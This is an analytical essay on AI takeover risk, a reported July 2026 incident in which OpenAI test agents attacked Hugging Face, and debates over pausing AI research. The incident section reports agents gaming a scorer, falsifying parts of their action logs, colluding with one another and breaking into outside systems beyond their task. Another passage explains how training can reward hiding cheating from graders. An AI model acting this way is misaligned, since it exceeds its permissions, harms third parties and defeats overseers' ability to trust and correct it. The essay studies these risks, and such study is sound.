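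So Erdil's scepticism about dates is not a reason to relax. It still leaves a 20% chance that AI will outperform every human expert before 2029, little more than two years away. Few governments would ignore a 20% chance of a major war over the same period. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that society needs a sensible plan at either probability.

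## Would such an AI try to take control?

An AI that could overthrow a government would not necessarily try. Many armies could overthrow the governments they serve, but most never try. Christiano expects an attempt because he thinks training on reward can give agents goals that are easier to reach with more power and less human interference. Slower AI progress would only postpone the problem if he is right about this, but even superintelligence next year might not lead to a takeover if he is wrong.

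Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) had gone further than Christiano a year earlier. *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, argued that a superintelligence would very likely have goals and that they would very likely be the wrong ones. They expect human extinction if anyone builds one with methods like today's. The usual argument for expecting extinction is that training leaves an AI with a jumble of strange drives that happened to earn high scores, that the world it would like best contains nothing humans value, and that a superintelligence could bring that world about.

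The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks this asks too much of AI motives. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he replies that an AI with alien motives can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. For a takeover, those would be the occasions when the AI could actually seize power. His broader plan is for developers to control both what AI systems want and what options they have.

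Whether an AI tries to take control can depend on its options as well as its motives. Suppose an AI expects to get 60% of what it wants by cooperating, all of it by a successful takeover and nothing by a failed one. If the chance of success is p, an attempt is worth p to it and cooperation is worth 0.6, so it attempts a takeover only when p is above 60%. With the same motives, it would behave perfectly if its chance of success were 5% but not if it were 70%. An AI that refused to seize power whatever the odds would be much safer, but when the chance of success is 5%, nobody could tell the two apart by watching them.

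### Does good behaviour now predict good behaviour later?

Erdil and Kokotajlo debated this question on 27 November, though not in reply to Christiano's argument about reward. Patel said an important crux between them was how well future AIs would treat people once the AIs far outnumbered and outthought them, and how much it matters that current AIs "by and large, seem to be pretty nice". Erdil's stated disagreement with Christiano was over speed.

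Erdil and Kokotajlo presumably give different weight to how nicely current AIs behave. Patel introduced Erdil as someone who doesn't expect AI to kill everyone in the next few years. Kokotajlo expects people to lose control unless the companies slow down, so he can't find current behaviour very comforting.

They also discussed whether superintelligence would be more like descendants or invaders. Parents expect their children to take over eventually, and most don't mind. If power passed permanently to kind AI "descendants", that would still count as a takeover, so someone who expects this outcome could accept Christiano's probabilities and be much less alarmed by them. Christiano has argued that AI could plausibly be at least somewhat nice to people, as humans are somewhat nice to animals. But humans also farm animals by the billion, so the outcome for people could still be very bad even if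 AI were somewhat nice to them.

The hopeful argument is that the next models will probably behave well because today's models usually do what people ask and rarely try to harm anyone, and companies will train the next ones in similar ways. This is ordinary induction, and it deserves some weight.

Models can recognise tests, as Christiano points out, and this weakens the argument somewhat. But it can't explain all of their good behaviour, since they also behave well for ordinary users who aren't testing them.

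Evidence from ordinary use is less helpful for predicting what a model would do if it had the opportunity to take control. No model has yet been able to overthrow a government, so nobody has observed whether one would refrain. A more capable model will face choices that no earlier one faced, and good conduct in a chat window may be weak evidence of how it would choose.

Training may also reward concealment. Suppose a grader catches nine in ten of an agent's attempts to cheat and marks those down. Training then discourages cheating in general, but it also reinforces whatever was different about the attempts the grader missed, which may only be that the agent hid them better. The developer sees less cheating whether the agent is cheating less or hiding it better.

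### What OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face provides some evidence on all three objections. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, and had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", data that proves the break-in. By mistake, some of the tasks were impossible.

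Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the incident for METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. The roughly 1,200 agents involved found one another on an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task. But they expected the automated scorer to read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained by cheating. They spent the next few days trying to fool the scorer, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up the check they were trying to beat, so the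 original cheat would have worked.

OpenAI says in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level control of one cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Fortune (2026) reported that they also broke into accounts on four other services. Dubach (2026) notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it shipped, although the agents did reach five customer datasets.

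Hugging Face found the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company then used AI agents to reconstruct what had happened from more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July, and connected it to the attack the next day.

OpenAI called the agents' actions unintended and a by-product of their attempts to solve the tests. That is true but somewhat understated, since many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible and were trying to get a passing score anyway. OpenAI also said that the model behind most of the activity was a prototype it never intended to release, and that the guardrails in its products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. This should reassure its customers, but it is less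 reassuring about Christiano's scenario, which begins with agents that a company uses internally.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

### What the agents' reasoning shows

The investigators could read the agents' written reasoning, which makes the incident much more informative than an ordinary hack. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the board's research into cheating and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

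Whether such models "mostly behave well" depends on which agents one counts. The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of all the agents OpenAI had launched. But of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. These weren't typical agents, because many had found the board while looking for a way to cheat. Still, the overall rate of bad behaviour was low because few agents were in a situation where misbehaving was easy and looked useful, not because each agent was unlikely to misbehave.

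The evidence on concealment is mixed. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues examined were clearly interested in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% falsified small parts of it. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to trick the automated scorer, not people.

The agents made no similar effort to disguise their reasoning. The investigators weren't sure why, but they suggest it may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on that reasoning, so the agents may never have learned to hide it from a scorer. If so, the agents hid only the kind of thing that training had graded, as one would expect if training rewards concealment. The agents may instead have got the idea from the research paper that describes the test.

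### Is a takeover the same thing on a larger scale?

Häggström called the takeover Christiano fears a "Hugging Face-incident-on-steroids". The comparison fits how a takeover might begin better than how it would end.

| | Hugging Face incident | Christiano's takeover scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Where it starts | Agents inside an AI company | Agents inside an AI company |
| Scale | About 1,200 agents | Eventually billions of copies |
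| What the agents control | Parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems | The company, internet infrastructure and finally the government |
| Whom they deceive | Mainly an automated scorer | People |
| What they want | A passing score | Not specified, but power helps them get it |
| How it ends | Many runs finish and Hugging Face cuts access | People can't end it |

The first steps have already happened on a small scale. Agents cooperated without permission, ignored limits they understood, and broke into their own developer's systems and another company's. OpenAI reports that the agents kept compromising its infrastructure after Hugging Face had shut them out.

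However, the agents had no lasting foothold of the kind a takeover requires. On 12 July many runs ended, including those of all the attack's central coordinators that investigators had identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. A developer can stop agents that run on its own computers, but in Christiano's scenario the agents copy themselves elsewhere first. OpenAI could have stopped these agents at any time, but it didn't yet know about the attack.

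The difference in aims is harder to assess. An agent that wants a passing score within hours would gain little from controlling the US government, so a larger version of this incident wouldn't obviously be an attempt to take power. Wanting a passing score doesn't sound like a reason to break into another company either, but the agents did so because they thought access would help, which is close to what Christiano predicts for agents trained on reward. An agent with a goal that lasted for months, such as running a research programme, would have more use for money, computers and freedom from interruption. Much therefore depends on whether training for longer tasks also produces longer-lasting goals, which a test that ran for a few days can't settle.

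The incident also complicates the idea that each agent simply maximises its own reward. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. The sacrifice was often small, because recruiters looked for agents that had little left to lose. But such cooperation could make a group harder to stop, since the project continues when one member fails.

The agents also wasted days on a check that didn't exist. Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed the idea that misalignment itself will slow down AI's improvement of AI. An AI company whose automated researchers behaved like these agents would have trouble making progress and knowing which of their results to believe, including results about safety.

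METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances, which is close to the question a takeover forecast needs to answer. The incident makes it hard to argue that AI agents won't cross lines they recognise, but it provides little evidence about how often they would try to gain power they could keep.

The incident may still be better evidence than later ones will provide, because these agents left their reasoning in plain view and more capable ones might not. Patel (2026) subtitled *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview with one of the investigators, with the remark that this "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get".

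### Are people with AI the greater danger?

In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the technology journalist Carl Franzen (2026) argues that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's continued existence. He wrote it on 21 September, seven weeks before the first Toronto lecture, in response to Jacob Coxon's resignation and the warnings from Anthropic staff that followed. If he is wrong, he thinks people could fight back, partly with other powerful AIs on their side. He considers it much more likely that people will use AI to hurt and kill one another.

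His claim about intelligence is the weak part of his argument. Very clever people can be cruel, and someone can understand why an act is wrong and still do it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was unethical and went ahead anyway. An AI could also value humanity's existence and still take control, perhaps for what it considered humanity's own good.

Friendly AIs are a better defence and might well help to detect or resist a hostile one, but people would have to know which AIs were friendly. Two different OpenAI models took part in the July attack, and the agents readily recruited one another. AIs from rival developers might be less willing to cooperate with one another, though that would need testing before anyone relied on it.

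Franzen could be right that misuse is the greater danger, and Christiano could still be right that there is a 10% risk of takeover. Misuse requires an AI that obeys the person misusing it, whereas a takeover requires one that people can't control. Better alignment would therefore reduce the risk of takeover but do little to prevent misuse, and it might even make AI more useful to a dictator.

Other sceptics also spoke up before the lectures. In an interview from 8 October, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), Kaplan gave his view of what the rogue-agent incidents did and didn't show, and of where the real risks lie.

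On policy, Franzen is closer to Christiano than his headline suggests. He sees great value in domestic and international political agreements and in cooperation between companies on AI security. His argument also supports better protection for model weights, since anyone who steals a powerful model can use it to harm others.

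## Should AI companies stop improving their training methods now?

Christiano wants AI companies to stop looking for better training methods until they can protect their model weights and research secrets, which he thinks might take six to twelve months. He argues that an adversary could steal any improvement they make before then, and race ahead if the companies later slowed down for safety.

The case for a pause of about six months is fairly good if both OpenAI and Anthropic join. It is weaker if one company stops alone or if the pause lasts a year. Few people have responded to the proposal itself, because most of the public argument about pausing is about other measures.

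### Three kinds of pause

On the podcast, Christiano asked for a halt to algorithmic progress. A company that agreed could apparently still sell its models, buy more chips and train a larger model with the methods it already had.

A halt to all frontier development would be stricter, because no company could train a more capable model by any method. Christiano came close to asking for this in Toronto, when he talked about not training GPT-7 while better safeguards were being developed.

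The loosest option is for companies to slow down together under agreed rules, which would limit how quickly they improved AI or what they could do with a new model at first.

The effect of stopping depends heavily on which activity stops. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that delaying a pre-training run by six weeks while research continued would postpone dangerous AI by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true delay is slightly longer. The estimate comes from modelling by the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts had badly underestimated the recent speed-up, so the exact figure deserves little trust. But if it is roughly right, Christiano was wise to focus on research methods, because a company that only postpones a training run can use the time to find a better way to do it.

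### Who answered Christiano?

Häggström responded sympathetically to the proposal the day after the podcast. He wrote that people must "quickly steer away" from the danger, but did not say whether this pause was the way to do it. Mowshowitz also relayed the proposal and approved of the interview as a whole, though he would rather nobody built superintelligence.

No AI company, government or security specialist is known to have replied directly to the proposal, though a less prominent reply may exist. A security specialist's opinion would be especially useful, because the length of the pause depends on how quickly the companies could make theft difficult.

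Shortly before the podcast, two researchers argued on LessWrong for stopping. Irving (2026) wrote on 3 November, in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, that one leading company should be willing to stop first. The company would halt its large training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capabilities research, and move the staff to alignment and products. If other companies didn't follow, it would resume.

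A week later, Katja Grace (2026) wrote in *Live disagreements with people around me* that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much stopping. She thinks there is little risk of an extremely long pause, because people are unlikely to forget such a valuable technology. She compared the worry to someone on fire not wanting to be put out in case they can never get warm again.

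### Erdil and Kokotajlo on pausing and on China

Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Patel titled one chapter of their 27 November debate "Why Ege thinks it's too early to pause". He also put an unattributed quotation at the top of the page: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." The quotation fits Erdil's position, but the chapter title is better evidence of what he thinks.

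Kokotajlo, who expects people to lose control of AI unless the companies slow down, had already proposed a slowdown. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, his "Plan A" is a deal between the United States and China that each side can verify. Its first principle is to buy time by prohibiting rapid intelligence explosions. Rodriguez and Cox write that in this scenario superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade in which people solve alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible.

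He is less keen on one company stopping alone at the last minute. In an earlier interview with Rodriguez, he called that a "terrifying path", even though it leads to the good ending of his group's *AI 2027* scenario. He also thought it "quite plausible" that China would steal an American company's model weights, a worry he shares with Christiano but reached independently.

Patel, summarising what Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on, wrote that "we should stop antagonizing China" if superintelligence is likely to require a global treaty. Someone who thinks a treaty is impossible or unnecessary would have less reason to follow this advice.

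The AI Futures Project took a firmer position on 1 December, when Lifland wrote that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he wrote, American companies should resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland's pause is broader than Christiano's and is meant mainly to secure a treaty, while Christiano's is meant to prevent theft.

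### What Amodei proposes

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow down without stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), published two months before Christiano's lectures, he said he had become more cautious for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

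In 2023, he thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are useful enough to study that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, and governments would try to coordinate with China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

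On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), Amodei called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit the use of AI to improve itself, and pace development at the frontier.

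The most concrete limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. People and older models could continue the research meanwhile. The rule would slow the feedback loop that worries Christiano, but thieves could still take any improvements the company found.

Lifland estimates that the rule would delay AI able to do all AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version. Keeping that up throughout the transition would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively.

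Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time people need to reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making it very small would take many years of slowdown. That is far longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks it would require an international agreement. He reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown could be enough, though Amodei doesn't say so outright. If Lifland is right, the two months gained from a waiting period and the year gained from Christiano's pause would both be far too short.

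| | Replying to Christiano? | Halt better methods until security improves | Halt frontier development | Slow down together under rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Does not apply | Yes | Temporarily, in the lectures | Yes |
| Häggström | Yes | Sympathetic, but no explicit endorsement | Not stated | Not stated |
| Mowshowitz | Yes | No separate verdict | Would rather nobody built superintelligence | Supports parts of Amodei's plan |
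| Erdil | On timing | Too early to pause | Too early to pause | Not stated |
| Lifland | No | As part of a wider pause | Yes, pause AI research and development now | Yes, including with China |
| Irving | No | In one version | Yes, but resume if others don't follow | Hopes others will join |
| Grace | No | Not stated | Stop dangerous AI soon | Not stated |
| Amodei | No | Not stated | No | Yes |

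### What have companies and governments done?

Many people inside the companies had asked for a slower pace before Christiano spoke. DW11 (2026) noted in *DW11's Shortform* that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer and some of Anthropic's co-founders, but no chief executives. Cawley (2026) reported in September, in *'No one is prepared for the consequences'*, that OpenAI's chief scientist was saying AI development needed to slow down.

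Parekh (2026) wrote in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with Amodei by the evening of the day he published his first essay. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier.

Anthropic and OpenAI have taken modest steps so far. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has announced that it will allow some form of them, according to Mowshowitz. OpenAI also offered its measure of how well its models predict unseen text as a way to track the pace of progress. Neither company has announced a halt to algorithmic research.

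The US government has shown it can intervene, at least over products. Parekh says that in June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. In September the White House issued its Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. He says it also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

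In September, TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China had called the companies' proposals a "Cold War tactic". That reaction is understandable, since Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei also supports three bills to hold China back. Lifland would use the measures against China only if negotiations failed. Chinese officials may find it easier to believe in an American slowdown if the United States isn't also trying to widen its lead, though export controls would make the slowdown safer for American companies.

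One advantage of Christiano's pause is that a company could begin it without a new law, since legislation is uncertain. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the Congress that convenes in January could pass a bill, though the White House might resist it. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

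### Would a company that paused lose its lead?

Anthropic has objected to one company pausing alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider deliberation that is missing. Amodei's concern about authoritarian states applies the same objection to countries.

Irving answers that a company can stop, see whether others follow, and resume if they don't, so it risks a few months of progress rather than its whole future. He admits that promises of this kind are difficult to make because the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were really following, and companies don't usually act on such evidence.

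American companies' lead over China may be long enough for a short pause. In *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker 2026), a LessWrong user argued that they could slow down for about a month without losing it. Another user replied that, on an index of AI ability, the best Chinese model released in October scored at a level that an American model had first passed six months earlier.

Whether a six-month lead would survive Christiano's pause depends on how much progress comes from better methods. Under the assumptions behind Cotra's estimate for Anthropic, about three-quarters of progress now comes from better methods and the rest from more computing power. Companies that stopped improving their methods would therefore advance at a quarter of their present speed. After six months, they would have made a month and a half of progress while their Chinese rivals made six months' worth, cutting their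 lead to a month and a half. After twelve months, they would be three months behind.

My calculation probably overstates the downside of the pause. I assumed that Chinese companies would keep up their pace with no new American methods to copy, but Christiano thinks such methods spread even without theft. American companies also have unreleased models that the index doesn't count. On the other hand, his six to twelve months may be too short. The argument about China depends on keeping out Chinese intelligence, which is much harder than keeping out the "extremely unsophisticated actors" he described.

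One American company's lead over another is usually much shorter, so the objection is stronger against a pause by OpenAI or Anthropic alone. A joint pause would avoid this problem, but the companies may not be free to arrange one. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

### Could outsiders check that research had stopped?

Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that two rivals don't need to trust each other if they agree on warning signs and enforceable brakes. But each side still needs enough confidence that the other is also restrained. Amodei likewise accepts that verifying compliance will be hard.

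A halt to algorithmic research is especially hard to verify. A very large training run needs a great many chips for weeks or months, but someone can think of a better method anywhere and test it in a small experiment that might look like ordinary debugging. A company could also let researchers build up ideas during the pause and use them all when it ended.

The best reply comes from Amodei's first step, because an evaluator who can read internal documents and talk to staff has a reasonable chance of noticing whether a research team is still working. Amodei points to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. Lifland's preferred limit, a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, would also be easier to check than a ban on improving training methods, since the evaluators could count chips.

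OpenAI's measure of text prediction could also help detect improvements in training methods. If a new model predicted text much better than its computing power and the old methods could explain, the company had probably improved its methods. This check would miss advances in reinforcement learning, and it would be possible only after the company had trained the model.

These replies work better between OpenAI and Anthropic than between the United States and China. Evaluators would also need accounts on the companies' systems, which would give thieves more people to target. That risk is manageable, but adding it conflicts with the pause's purpose of preventing theft.

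### Would a pause now make a later one harder?

Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. A related objection is that if companies pause before the danger is obvious and nothing bad happens, people may decide the alarm was false and resist a second pause when it matters more.

The case for pausing later depends on how soon superintelligence might arrive. Suppose the companies can pause only once, either now or in a year. If there is a one-in-three chance that next year will be too late, as Christiano's estimate for superintelligence would suggest, the later pause has to be 1.5 times as useful as a pause now to be worth waiting for. At Erdil's odds, roughly 5% a year, it has to be only about 1.05 times as useful. Waiting is therefore quite reasonable on Erdil's forecast but a serious risk on Christiano's.

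However, Christiano's pause may not prevent a later one, since he wants it partly to make slowing down later safer. It also needs less public support than a treaty or a ban, because the companies could justify it to their staff and investors as a way to protect valuable secrets. Even people who have never thought about an AI takeover can understand why a company would want better security before it develops more secrets worth stealing.

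Some public support also exists already. Stanton quotes the view that voters in the November midterms showed they were "unhappy about AI". But many of them were probably thinking of jobs or scams, and support based on those concerns may not last through a long pause meant to prevent loss of control of AI.

### Would better security make it easier to race?

Christiano's own argument about theft leads to an objection that none of the commentators above raises. Once its work is secure, a company could use its lead to be careful, but it could also go faster because it would no longer worry about an adversary stealing what it builds. It might also come out of the pause with more chips and a stock of untested ideas.

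However, fear of theft doesn't seem to be slowing the companies down much now. OpenAI and Anthropic have both kept improving their models despite the recent intrusions. So better security shouldn't speed them up very much, and it would remove one of their better excuses for not slowing down later.

Even so, it would be a mistake to make security the only condition for ending the pause. A company could agree in advance to resume under a limit such as Amodei's waiting period, with evaluators already on site to check that it complied. Christiano's proposal would make it safer to slow down, and Amodei's would then require the company to do so.
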